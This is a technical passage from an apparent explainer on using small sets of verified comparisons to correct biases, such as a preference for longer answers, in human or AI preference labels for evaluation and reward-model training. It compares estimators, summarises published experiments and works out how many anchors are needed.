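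Suppose the verified labels favour the longer answer in 52% of 200 anchors, while raters choose it in 68% of those anchors and 65% of a pool of 10,000 pairs. Residual correction subtracts the 3-point difference between the raters' two rates from 52%, which gives 49%. The weighted version multiplies that difference by the optimal λ, 0.54, before subtracting it, which gives 52 − 0.54 × 3 = 50.4%.

With the same numbers of anchors and pairs, the methods have these margins of error in the running example:

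| Method | Expected estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' labels alone | 65% | ±0.9 points |
| Verified labels alone | 50% | ±6.9 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 50% | ±11.4 points |
| Residual correction | 50% | ±6.7 points |
| Weighted residual correction | 50% | ±5.9 points |

The uncorrected estimate is the most precise, but it is wrong by 15 points. The Rogan-Gladen estimator is less precise than the verified labels alone because it uses the anchors only to estimate flip rates. A random set of anchors also gives a direct estimate of how often the longer answer is better, which the Rogan-Gladen estimator doesn't use.

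As raters' accuracy approaches chance, the covariance and λ approach zero, so the weighted estimate relies increasingly on the verified labels. It therefore avoids the instability of the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Fiedler simulated comparisons of two systems with a progressively worse judge, and the intervals from weighted correction still contained the true difference about as often as they should.

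In practice, analysts estimate λ from the anchors. This can bias the corrected rate in small samples, but the bias disappears as the anchor set grows. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on satellite data covering 1,596 regions of the Amazon, using a model's predictions of deforestation and the known outcomes. When they treated most of the regions as verified, ordinary residual correction gave wider intervals than the verified data alone, while the weighted version gave narrower intervals than either. On more than 1.3 million galaxy images with very accurate predictions, the weight made almost no difference.

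### A comparison using AI judges

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the methods for AI judges, treating human labels as the truth. They prove that with random anchors and a large sample, residual correction has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimator whenever the judge is better than chance but imperfect. They also prove that for binary labels, no standard method has a smaller large-sample variance than optimally weighted correction.

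These results apply equally to human raters, because the formulas use only a verified and an unverified set of labels, and the proofs do not depend on whether a person or a model produced the unverified labels. However, the proofs assume that comparisons are independent, which may not hold when one person labels hundreds of pairs with the same habits. An analyst can account for this by resampling whole raters instead of single labels when calculating the margin of error, much as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resampled whole papers.

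Chen and colleagues first ran simulations with 2,000 items each. They varied the true rate from 10% to 90%, set q₀ and q₁ to 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, and verified 1%, 5% or 10% of the items. They repeated every combination 1,000 times. When q₀ and q₁ were equal, intervals from weighted correction were typically 35 to 55% narrower than those from ordinary residual correction. When both were 0.6, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the weighted ones. When only 1% of items were verified, the Rogan-Gladen estimates were also considerably biased.

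They then used votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. Each pair of models had between 414 and 494 votes, and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged the same answers. In each of 1,000 runs, the researchers used a random 10% of the votes as anchors and hid the rest. The judges were weak, with q₀ + q₁ − 1 between 0.14 and 0.46. A good method's 90% intervals should contain the true rate about 90% of the time and be as narrow as possible.

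| Method | Intervals containing the true rate | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 100% | 76–96 points |
| Residual correction | slightly over 90% | 35–44 points |
| Weighted residual correction | about 90% | 27–30 points |

An interval 76 points wide rules out little. Intervals computed from the judges' uncorrected labels were unreliable in another way, because they contained the true rate nearly always for one combination of judge and models but never for several others.

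The comparison does not include an estimate from the verified votes alone. By the standard formula, 41 to 49 votes give a 90% interval about 23 to 26 points wide, narrower than any in the table. Weighted correction was clearly the best way to use these judges, but they seem to have added little or no precision to the human votes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* reports a similar result for the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which was less precise than human votes alone for all seven AI judges tested on Chatbot Arena. The amount of verification work that raters' labels can save therefore depends on the labels' accuracy.

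Since Arena votes are themselves unverified, the experiment shows only that the methods can recover one set of labels from another.

### When the anchors have a different mix of answers

The Rogan-Gladen estimator can stay accurate when the anchors are not a random sample of the pool, provided the raters' flip rates are the same in both. Suppose the longer answer is better in 75% of the anchor pairs but only 50% of the pairs in the pool. The Rogan-Gladen estimate is still 50%. Residual correction gives 62.5%, because the raters choose the longer answer in 77.5% of the anchors, which is 2.5 points too often, and so it subtracts 2.5 points from the pool's measured 65% instead of 15. Weighted correction is also biased, because it starts from the 75% in the anchors.

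*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* confirms this in a simulation that held the true rate in the main data at 50% and varied it in the anchors from 25% to 75%. Only the Rogan-Gladen estimator remained unbiased. It therefore suits constructed pairs, where the analyst decides how often the longer answer is better, provided that raters make mistakes on them at the same rates as on ordinary pairs. If those rates differ, it is biased too. Fiedler shows that reusing one system's error rates for another can even reverse which of the two appears better.

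Weighted residual correction is the better choice when the anchor set is random. If the anchor set's mix was chosen deliberately, the analyst can use the Rogan-Gladen estimator, provided there is good reason to think that the flip rates measured on the anchors also apply to the rest of the data and that the estimator's denominator is well above zero.

### A corrected average does not correct the labels

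A correction estimated for the whole pool may be wrong for part of it. In the earlier example, half of the pairs are factual questions and half are essays. Suppose the longer answer is better in half of the pairs of each type. Raters choose the longer essay 77.5% of the time. Subtracting the pool's average error of 15 points gives 62.5%, and using the pool's flip rates gives 75%, but the correct share is 50%. To estimate the share for essays, the analyst needs anchors that are essays.

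The correction also does not identify which individual labels are wrong. In the running example, raters made 250 mistakes in 1,000 pairs, 200 in favour of the longer answer and 50 in favour of the shorter one. The correction gives only the difference, which is that raters chose the longer answer 150 times too often.

Reversing labels until the overall preference rate is correct would make the labels less accurate. Suppose the analyst reverses a random 150 of the 650 labels that favour the longer answer. The share favouring the longer answer falls to the correct 50%, but only about 46 of the reversed labels were wrong. The other 104 were right, so the number of mistakes rises from 250 to about 308. A developer training a reward model on these labels has to correct the training calculation instead of the labels.

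## How is the bias removed when training a reward model or policy?

Developers use preference labels to train either a reward model or, in some methods, the policy, which is the language model that writes the answers. Researchers have used small sets of verified labels to correct this training in four ways: building the raters' error rates into the training formula, subtracting measured error from the training loss, finding suspect labels, and guiding the relabelling of the unverified data. All four take more work than treating the verified labels as extra training data.

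### Adding the anchors to the training data

Suppose a developer adds 200 verified comparisons to 10,000 that have the bias of the running example. The share of labels that favour the longer answer falls from 65% to 64.7%. A reward model whose only input is length then scores longer answers 0.61 higher than shorter ones, instead of 0.62, when the correct difference is zero. Even if verified labels replaced a fifth of the raters' labels, the share would be 62% and the difference 0.49.

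The developer can give each anchor more weight, but the bias shrinks only in proportion to the raters' share of the total weight. Removing it entirely requires giving the raters' labels zero weight, which discards most of the data.

A developer can also train on the raters' labels first and fine-tune on the anchors last. In the length-only model, if training continued until the model fitted 200 anchors, the difference would move from 0.62 towards zero, with a 95% margin of error of about ±0.28. If training stopped halfway, half of the bias would remain. A real reward model has billions of parameters and could memorise 200 comparisons without losing its general preference for length, so the developer would need to check for remaining bias on other anchors kept out of training.

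### Training through the raters' error rates

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, introduced a method called Gold Loss Correction. They designed it for classifiers of images and text, before developers commonly trained chatbots on preference labels. It has four steps:

1. Train a model on the unverified labels, so that it predicts what label a rater would give to any item.
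2. Run this model on the verified items. For each correct label, average the predicted probabilities of the raters' labels. The averages form a table called a corruption matrix.
3. Train a second model to predict the correct label. Before comparing its output with a rater's label, multiply the output by the matrix, which turns a prediction about the truth into a prediction about the rater. For verified items, skip the multiplication.
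4. After training, discard the matrix and use the second model's own output.

For two possible labels, the matrix is another way to write the raters' flip rates. In the running example, its rows are 90% and 10% when the longer answer is better, and 40% and 60% when the shorter one is.

Let s be the second model's probability that the longer answer is better. The predicted chance that a rater chooses the longer answer is 0.9s + 0.4(1 − s). Raters choose it 65% of the time, so the best fit is s = 50%, which gives the longer answer no extra reward. This is the Rogan-Gladen calculation, done during training.

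The matrix also changes how much each label counts. In the running example, a label for the longer answer is right 69% of the time, and a label for the shorter answer is right 86% of the time. If the second model gives both answers in a pair an equal chance of being better, training through the matrix has the same effect as replacing the two labels with these probabilities. If that model already gives the shorter answer a 90% chance of being better, a rater's choice of the longer one has only a 20% chance of being right, and the model moves very little towards the longer answer. The method therefore discounts a label more heavily when the content of the answers is evidence against it.

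The verified items do not need raters' labels, because the first model predicts them. This helps when the raters are no longer available, but it assumes that once an item's content is known, the correct label adds no information about the rater's choice. Hendrycks and colleagues prove that this holds if every item has one definite correct label. The first model must also predict raters well. If its only input were length, it would predict a 65% chance that raters choose the longer answer in every pair. Both rows of the matrix would then be the same, making the correction impossible. An anchor set avoids the problem because it contains the raters' own labels.

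Hendrycks and colleagues compared the method with training on the verified labels alone and with training on all the labels without correction, which amounts to mixing the anchors in with the other labels. One of their datasets, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, contains film review sentences labeled positive or negative, so it has two possible labels, as a preference comparison does. They corrupted the labels at eleven strengths, and the table gives the approximate average test error across them, in percent.

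| Corruption and share verified | Verified labels only | All labels, uncorrected | Gold Loss Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to half of labels reversed, 5% verified | 45.4 | 27.5 | 24.2 |
| Up to all labels reversed, 5% verified | 45.4 | 50.2 | 24.9 |
| Up to half of labels reversed, 25% verified | 26.1 | 26.5 | 21.7 |
| Up to all labels reversed, 25% verified | 26.1 | 48.7 | 21.7 |

The correction beat both alternatives in every row, but its large advantage over mixing came from cases where most of the labels were wrong. A model trained on reversed labels learns the opposite of the truth, and a few hundred verified sentences are enough to reveal this. When at most half of the labels were reversed, as one would hope with paid raters, the gain over mixing was 3.3 to 4.8 percentage points. Positive and negative labels were also equally likely to flip in this two-label task, so the corruption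 did not resemble a preference for longer answers.

Most of the gain came from using the verified labels to estimate the matrix, not from training on them. When Hendrycks and colleagues still trained on the verified labels but estimated the matrix without them, average error on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, rose from 6.9% to 37.3%. In one test on images, replacing the estimated matrix with the true one improved the result by less than 1 percentage point.

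Hendrycks and colleagues did not test fine-tuning on the anchors as a last step, but they made a relevant comparison with distillation, which trains a classifier on verified labels alone and then uses its predictions to improve the other labels. On a dataset of a million clothing photographs, distillation did much worse than Gold Loss Correction when there were few verified labels. They explain that a classifier fine-tuned on so few examples generalises poorly, whereas the matrix has few numbers to estimate. Gold Loss Correction's advantage shrank as the verified set grew.

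### Why one matrix is not enough

A developer who uses a single matrix assumes that raters make mistakes at the same rates on every comparison with the same correct answer. In the earlier example with two types of prompt, raters chose the longer answer for 52.5% of factual questions and 77.5% of essays, although it was better in half of each. Suppose the reward model's inputs include the type of prompt as well as the length, and the developer trains it through the matrix for the whole pool.

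| Type of prompt | Extra reward for length, uncorrected | Extra reward, one matrix | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.10 | −1.10 | 0 |
| Essays | 1.24 | 1.10 | 0 |

The correction barely helps with essays and creates a strong preference for short answers to factual questions, where the raters had almost no bias. The overall preference rate is exactly right, so checking the average would not reveal these errors.

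A developer can estimate a separate matrix for each type of prompt, or replace the matrix with a fitted bias model that adds an offset for features such as length. The offsets account for the raters' bias during training, and the developer removes them afterwards.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested errors that vary with content by using labels from a weak image classifier, whose mistakes depended on the individual picture. Only 40% of its labels on CIFAR-10 were correct. Correction lowered the test error from 28.3% to 26.9% with 1% of the labels verified, and from 25.9% to 19.2% with 10% verified. They suggest that the gain with 1% verified was small because the classifier's mistakes were not strongly biased in one direction, so ordinary training could already average out much of the error.

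### Subtracting the error from the loss

Residual correction, which prediction-powered inference uses for averages, can also correct a training loss. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia et al., 2026) applies it to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. DPO treats an answer's reward r as β × log(π / π₀), where π is the answer's probability under the model being trained, π₀ is its probability under the original model, and β sets the penalty for drifting from the original. The loss for each comparison is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), as for an ordinary reward model.

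Their raters are AI judges and their verified labels come from people, or from a stronger model that stands in for people. The formula is equally valid for human raters. Debiased DPO, or DDPO, minimises

corrected loss = average loss in the pool − average over the anchors of w × (loss with the rater's label − loss with the verified label)

The weight w is 1 if the anchors are a random sample of the pool. An anchor has no effect when the rater and the verifier agree, because the two losses are then equal. If they disagree, the difference between the losses depends only on the difference in reward between the two answers.

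In the running example, let d be the extra reward for longer answers, and suppose again that the model sees only length. The correction works as follows:

1. In 20% of the anchors, raters wrongly chose the longer answer. Each of these adds d to the corrected loss.
2. In 5%, they wrongly chose the shorter answer. Each of these subtracts d.
3. On average, the correction therefore adds 0.15d to the loss, which penalises a preference for length.
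4. The pool alone would lead to sigmoid(d) = 0.65. The penalty lowers this to 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.50, so d is zero.

Like residual correction of an average, DDPO does not need a model of how the raters err. In the example with two types of prompt, the anchors of each type correct the reward for that type, so the corrected rewards for essays and factual questions are both zero. This requires the anchor set to contain each type in about the same proportion as the pool, with enough anchors of each type to measure its error.

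The penalty has no lower limit. The ordinary loss for a comparison cannot go below zero, but a disputed anchor adds d for its pair, and the model can keep lowering the total by making d more negative. With 200 anchors and 10,000 other comparisons, each disputed anchor also has 50 times the weight of a comparison in the pool. A large model that can recognise individual anchors could therefore push their scores to extremes without correcting its general preference for length. The theory behind DDPO excludes this by assuming that rewards are bounded. In practice, a developer would have to limit training or the size of the scores, and test the result on fresh anchors.

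### Weights and the error bound

The anchors may contain answers written by a different model from the one that wrote the pool. Xia and colleagues then weight each anchor by the density ratio

w = [P(A) / Q(A)] × [P(B) / Q(B)]

An anchor's weight is the product of P/Q for its two answers, where P is the probability that the pool's model writes the answer and Q is the probability that the anchors' model writes it. If the first answer is twice as likely under the pool's model as under the anchors' model, and the second is three times as likely, the anchor counts six times. The weights adjust for differences in answers but not in prompts, so the anchors and the pool must have the same mix of prompts.

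Density ratios can vary widely for long texts, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words. Suppose the pool's model gives each word a probability 1% higher than the anchors' model does. For two answers of 200 words each, the ratio w is 1.01 to the power of 400, or about 54. A few anchors with ratios this large can dominate the correction.

Xia and colleagues prove that the expected reward of the trained model falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

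(1 / βε) × [√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν × (error in the weights)]

- **√(v/N)** is the error from having only N comparisons in the pool. The number v measures how flexible the model is, and a more flexible model needs more data.
- **√(vν/n)** is the error from having only n anchors. It is smaller when ν, the rate at which raters and verifiers disagree, is low.
- **√ν × (error in the weights)** disappears if the developer knows the weights exactly, and matters less when raters are mostly right.
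- **1 / βε** multiplies everything. It grows when the penalty β is weak, and when ε, the smallest probability or weight that the theory allows, is close to zero.

With 10,000 comparisons, 200 anchors and a disagreement rate of 25%, the first term is 0.010√v and the second is 0.035√v, so the anchors are the main source of error. Without the raters' labels, the corresponding term would be √(v/200), or 0.071√v. Although a quarter of the raters' labels are wrong, using them halves the term that depends on the anchors.

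The bound is useful for comparing these terms but not for predicting the error. Any single long answer has a tiny probability, so ε is tiny and the bound is very large. The bound also depends only on how often raters disagree with verifiers, so it is the same whether the raters' mistakes are random or all favour longer answers.

### What the DDPO experiments tested

Xia and colleagues began with datasets whose labels they treated as true and reversed 40% of the labels at random. They then restored the true labels for a random 20% of the comparisons, which served as anchors. They trained the uncorrected model on all the resulting labels, including the anchors, and about 32% of these labels were wrong. They trained a third model on the true labels for every comparison.

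In the first task, the language model had to write positive continuations of film reviews. Its win rate is the share of continuations that a sentiment classifier scored higher than the original model's. In the other tasks, an AI judge compared the model's answers with reference answers from the dataset.

| Task and source of errors | Mixed labels, uncorrected | DDPO | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
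| Film reviews, random reversals | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries, random reversals | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random reversals | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, labels from a weaker model | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

These results show that the correction can beat mixing, but the first three rows test it only on random error. If people prefer an answer 90% of the time, reversing 40% of labels at random lowers the observed rate to 58%. The implied difference in reward shrinks from 2.20 to 0.32, but the better answer still scores higher. A bias toward longer answers can instead make the worse answer score higher.

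Some of the verified labels came from language models. For the film reviews, GPT-4o-mini supplied the "human" labels. The summaries and the first dialogue test used annotations from people. In the last row, a language model with 30 billion parameters stood in for people, and one with 1.7 billion acted as the rater. The two models agreed on 62.4% of comparisons.

The weaker model's mistakes probably had some pattern, so the last row is the closest to a test of systematic bias. DDPO closed 60% of the gap between the mixture and the fully verified labels in that test, compared with 92% in the dialogue test with random reversals. The two tests also used different answers and different judges, so the type of error may not explain the whole difference. The larger model both supplied the verified labels and judged the results, so any bias it had would have counted as correct.

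The experiments do not include a model trained only on the restored 20% of labels, or one fine-tuned on those labels at the end of training. The film review task had 25,000 training reviews, so one comparison per review would have given about 5,000 anchors. That many correct labels might have been enough to train a good model without the others.

### Correcting a win rate during training

Xia and colleagues also propose a method that does not rely on the Bradley-Terry model, Debiased Identity Preference Optimization (DIPO). It trains a language model to maximise the probability that people prefer its answers to those of a reference model. Each round of training has four steps:

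1. The current model and the reference model answer the same prompts.
2. An AI judge compares the answers, which gives an estimated win rate.
3. On the anchors, the developer measures how far the judge's labels depart from the verified ones, giving more weight to answers that the current model is likely to write, and subtracts this error from the win rate.
4. The developer adjusts the model to raise the corrected win rate, less a penalty for drifting from the reference.

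DIPO needs a rater to judge new answers in every round. This is practical with an AI judge but hardly with people, so DDPO is the more realistic choice for human labels.

DIPO's main theoretical advantage is that the judge's error is multiplied by the error in estimating which model wrote the anchors. If each is 10%, their product is only 1%. However, the proofs that DIPO is as precise as possible, and that its final model is close to the best, assume that the judge's error shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows. A judge with a fixed preference for long answers violates that assumption.

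In the film review task, DIPO won 87.4% of comparisons, against 79.9% for the same method without correction. Another uncorrected method, which learns from a fixed set of answers, won 86.8% on film reviews and did slightly better than DIPO on summaries (73.1% against 71.7%). The choice of training procedure therefore mattered about as much as the correction. Giving the verified labels extra weight, by adding a separate estimate from them, raised DIPO to 89.6% on film reviews and 77.6% on summaries.

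### Finding labels that conflict with the anchors

A developer can also use anchors to decide which of the raters' labels to check. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimate how the reward model's loss on a small verified set would change if one training label counted slightly more. This estimate is called the label's influence:

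influence = −(gradient of the loss on the anchors) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the loss on the label)

A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model would raise a loss fastest, and H describes how the total training loss curves around the fitted model. A positive influence means that the label makes the model fit the anchors worse. The developer trains a reward model on all the labels, then examines the labels with the highest influence. Calculating influence exactly takes too much computation for a large model, so Min and colleagues approximate H and compress each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. The calculation then takes about 11 hours for 100,000 comparisons.

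The ranking depends on which features the reward model can represent. In the running example, a model that represents only length would give a positive influence to all 650 labels that favour the longer answer, so it would flag them all, although 450 are right. A model that also represents quality can better separate the 200 wrong labels from the right ones, because it cannot fit the wrong ones as easily alongside the rest of the data.

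Min and colleagues tested the method on 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful answer. They introduced a length bias by reversing 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer answer. In a separate test, they reversed 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic answer, as scored by language models. The verified set for length contained 2,629 comparisons in which the better answer was shorter. The set for sycophancy contained 171 comparisons in which the better answer did not flatter the user.

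A randomly chosen reversed label had higher influence than a randomly chosen untouched one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. Guessing would give 50%, and other scoring methods reached about 60%. About 50 verified comparisons were enough to get nearly all of this performance for length, and about 100 for sycophancy.

These figures are too low for automatic correction. To catch 80% of the labels reversed for length, the developer would also have to flag about 34% of the untouched labels. Only about 790 of the roughly 5,500 flagged labels, or 14%, would be planted errors. Some of the untouched labels may have been wrong from the start, but reversing all the flagged labels would still make many correct ones wrong.

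Min and colleagues also searched the original labels, to which they had added no errors, and had people examine the 100 most suspect comparisons and 100 chosen at random.

| Comparisons | Label wrong | Label right | Answers equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most suspect | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 chosen at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

A reviewer who works through the suspect list would find more than three times as many mistakes as one who checks labels at random. Reversing every label on the list without review would correct 47 and make 38 correct ones wrong.

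The choice of anchors strongly affects which labels rank highest. When the verified set instead contained comparisons in which the longer answer was better, the planted labels ranked below the untouched ones about 80% of the time. The method finds labels that conflict with whatever the anchors have in common, and in these sets the preferred answers were longer as well as better.

Min and colleagues saw the effect of reversing the most suspect labels when they retrained the reward model and measured its accuracy on pairs whose better answer was shorter and on pairs whose better answer was longer.

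| Training labels | Accuracy when the shorter is better | Accuracy when the longer is better |
|---|---|---|
| With planted length bias | 49.9% | 44.9% |
| After reversing the most suspect 9.84% | 64.1% | 38.1% |
| Original labels | 58.5% | 41.8% |

They suggest that the first column rose above the level for the original labels because the method also corrected labels that were already biased. Reversing so many labels may instead have given the model a preference for short answers, which would explain the fall in the second column equally well. The first column is also a favourable test, since the same comparisons had determined which labels to reverse. In the sycophancy experiment, accuracy similarly rose from 55.6% to 71.9% on the pairs used for selection and fell from 74.0% to 68.0% on pairs whose better answer was more sycophantic. A developer should therefore include anchors on both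 sides of the suspected bias when testing the retrained model.

Influence can also help correct the raters themselves. In a simulation by Min and colleagues, an expert labelled 432 comparisons and a non-expert labelled 8,218, and the two weighted correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity differently. The researchers used influence to split the non-expert's labels into helpful and harmful ones, then calculated the weights that best separated the two groups. The new weights raised the non-expert's agreement with the expert by 15.8%, but the reward model's accuracy by only 2.2%. The simulation gave both raters the same scores, whereas real raters might also differ from the expert in how they perceive correctness.

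### Reducing the weight of suspect labels

Instead of reversing suspect labels, a developer can make them count for less. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, add a reliability number β to the Bradley-Terry formula for each label (this is not the penalty β in DPO):

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β × [r(A) − r(B)])

β = sigmoid(k × (θ − D))

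D is an AI judge's estimate of the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The threshold θ sets where the discount begins, and k sets how sharply it increases. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a label with D = 0.1 has β = 0.98 and counts almost fully, while one with D = 0.9 has β = 0.02 and hardly counts. The judge scores the chosen answer as well as the question, so a rater who avoids the trap in a misleading question keeps full weight.

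Horter and colleagues used verified labels to check and tune the judge. For their larger dataset, they used 20 annotated examples of each type of bias to check whether the judge's scores pointed in the right direction, and inverted the scores where they did not. They chose k and θ using a separate set of questions with known answers, so the method used more than these 20 examples per type.

They tested it on multiple-choice questions designed to trigger biases such as anchoring, in which people rely too much on the first piece of information they receive. They simulated human raters by making the biased answer win three comparisons for every one that the correct answer won. After training on these labels, the language model gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time with weighting and 1.8% without it. Before this training, it was correct 42.4% of the time. Using the same lower β for every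 label did not help, as expected, because a common factor changes only the scale of the rewards.

The results depended on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 types of bias on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, weighting raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points compared with uncorrected training. For four types on which it was less than 55% accurate, the gain was at most 1 point. The biases tested did not include length or sycophancy. An AI judge that also favours longer answers might give full weight to the raters' worst labels.

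Even with a perfect judge, discarding wrong labels would not be equivalent to correcting them. If a developer discarded all 250 wrong labels in the running example, 450 of the remaining 750 (60%) would favour the longer answer. The length-only model would still score longer answers 0.41 higher, because the shorter answer was better in most of the discarded comparisons. Reversing the 250 labels would remove this difference. Discarding them would do less harm to a reward model that sees the content, since every label it learned from would be right, but it would have fewer examples of good short answers.

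### Using verified examples to relabel the rest

*Skywork-Reward-V2* takes the idea of verified labels as guidance to a much larger scale. Its developers collected 40 million comparisons from public sources, kept or relabelled 26 million of them and trained reward models on the result. They worked in eight rounds on about 1 million comparisons before extending the procedure to the rest. Each round has these steps:

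1. People verify a set of comparisons under a strict protocol, with search engines and other tools.
2. The developers train a reward model on labels from language models and test it on the human-verified set.
3. For each verified comparison, they search the unverified pool for up to eight similar ones. They take all eight if the reward model got the verified comparison wrong, and fewer the more confident it was in the right answer.
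4. Several language models relabel the comparisons found in this way. Their prompts include similar human-verified examples, and the developers combine their votes.

This directs new labels to the areas where the reward model is weakest. But the procedure does not measure the original labels' bias, so it has no guarantee like the one for residual correction. It works only as well as the language models generalise from the examples in their prompts.

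The developers tested the parts of the procedure in the first round, using average scores on reward model benchmarks. Relabelling by language models without verified examples raised the score by only 0.1 points, which may be chance. Adding similar verified examples to the prompts gained a further 0.9 points. Human curation had the largest effect, at 2.3 points. In a separate test the benefit of human work depended on what the annotators had to work with:

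| Human annotators had | Benchmark score | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also notes on the task and what to look for | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also the full protocol, with search and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

People who only read the two answers, as ordinary raters do, added little. An anchor set labelled that way would probably be a poor standard for correcting other people's labels.

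More data did not make up for poor labels. Adding 12 million uncurated comparisons did not improve the starting model, while a model trained on about 290,000 curated comparisons outperformed the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large. The developers also reversed the labels of comparisons that the procedure had rejected and added them to the training data, which raised the final score from 85.8 to 88.6. They did not check the reversed labels by hand, and they acknowledge that some may be wrong.

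One benchmark tests for bias by including pairs in which the worse answer has the more attractive style. The best model trained on the 26 million comparisons chose correctly in 86.5% of these pairs, compared with 54.0% for the strongest earlier open model. A model of similar size trained on the same data but built on a different language model reached 70.1%, so the labels alone do not account for the improvement.

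In the large-scale stage, one filter saves work by keeping the original label without further checks whenever the current reward model agrees with it. The filter therefore misses errors that the original raters and the reward model share, such as favouring an answer because it is longer. A developer could measure how often this happens by having experts check a random sample of the labels the filter kept.

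## How many verified comparisons are needed?

The number depends on what the analyst wants to learn. In the running example, about 80 randomly drawn anchors are enough to show that the raters are biased, but measuring how often a longer answer fools them takes more than 700.

| Purpose | Random anchors needed |
|---|---|
| Show that raters favour longer answers | 80 |
| Estimate the true preference rate within 5 points, by weighted residual correction | 279 |
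| The same, by plain residual correction | 350 |
| The same, from the verified labels alone | 384 |
| Estimate the 40% flip rate within 5 points | 740 |
| Estimate the true preference rate within 5 points, by the Rogan-Gladen formula | 1,014 |

These figures assume a very large pool of rater labels, independent comparisons, and correct verified labels. If the experts share the raters' bias, no number of anchors will remove it.

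### Calculating the numbers

To test for a length bias, the analyst scores each anchor +1 if the rater wrongly chose the longer answer, −1 if the rater wrongly chose the shorter one, and 0 if the rater was right. In the running example these outcomes have probabilities of 20%, 5% and 75%. The average score is 0.15, which is the bias, and the variance is 0.20 + 0.05 − 0.15² = 0.2275. The standard formula for the number of anchors is

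n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / bias²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a bias of this size. The required number of anchors is 7.84 × 0.2275 / 0.0225, or about 80. Among 80 anchors, the analyst would expect 20 mistakes, 16 of them favouring the longer answer.

Smaller biases take many more anchors to detect, because the formula divides by the square of the bias. If raters made the same number of mistakes but the bias were 7.5 points, the analyst would need about 340 anchors. Even after a bias is detected, its size remains uncertain. With 80 anchors, the 95% margin of error on the 15-point bias is about 10 points either way.

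For a chosen margin of error, the formula is

n = 1.96² × variance / margin²

The verified labels have a variance of 0.25 when the longer answer is better in half of the pairs, so a margin of 5 points requires 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025 = 384 anchors. Plain residual correction replaces 0.25 with 0.2275, the variance of the gap between raters' and verified labels, and so requires 350. Weighted correction multiplies 0.25 by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of label. Here ρ² is 0.275, so it requires 279. With a pool of only 10,000 comparisons, plain correction requires about 362 anchors and weighted correction about 282. If the pool is very large, halving the margin to 2.5 points quadruples the number of anchors.

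Estimating the flip rate takes more anchors because only some of them are relevant. Estimating a 40% rate within 5 points requires 3.84 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.0025, or about 370 anchors in which the shorter answer is better. Only half of the random anchors qualify, so the analyst has to verify about 740. Estimating the 10% flip rate requires about 140 anchors in which the longer answer is better, because the variance is lower.

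Anchors that share a rater provide less information than independent ones. If each rater labelled 20 of the anchors, and scores from the same rater had a correlation of 0.1, the analyst would need 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many anchors. The 80 anchors needed to detect the bias would become 232.

### Biases in a small share of comparisons

Suppose raters make mistakes mainly when an answer cites an invented source, and such answers appear in 2% of comparisons. A random sample of 500 anchors would contain about 10 of them. If raters are wrong in 40% of these cases, 10 anchors would give an estimate of that rate with a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 370 relevant anchors, and collecting that many by random sampling would mean verifying about 18,500 comparisons.

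The overall average would not reveal the problem either. Even if raters were wrong every time an invented source appeared, the preference rate would shift by at most 2 points, and the 500 anchors in the running example measure the average error only to within about 4 points.

A sample without a single mistake is also weaker evidence than it looks. If raters err at rate e, the chance of no mistakes in n anchors is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that the sample has not ruled out at 95% confidence:

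e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If 300 anchors contain no mistakes, the error rate could still be as high as 1%, and with 30 anchors it could be as high as about 10%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), a guide to using AI judges in small studies, therefore warns that perfect agreement on 30 samples "raises more questions than it answers". If 500 anchors contained no mistakes, the overall error rate would be below about 0.6%, but the rate on the 10 answers with invented sources could still be as high as 26%.

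If analysts can search for the suspect answers, for instance by looking for citations, they should draw anchors directly from them. Analysts who don't yet know what to look for can draw anchors at random instead. About 150 random anchors have a 95% chance of including at least one comparison of a kind that makes up 2% of the pool.

### How much can the raters' labels save?

Weighted correction reduces the number of anchors in the running example from 384 to 279, so each anchor does the work of 1.38 verified labels used alone. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that this factor has a ceiling:

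saving factor ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²)

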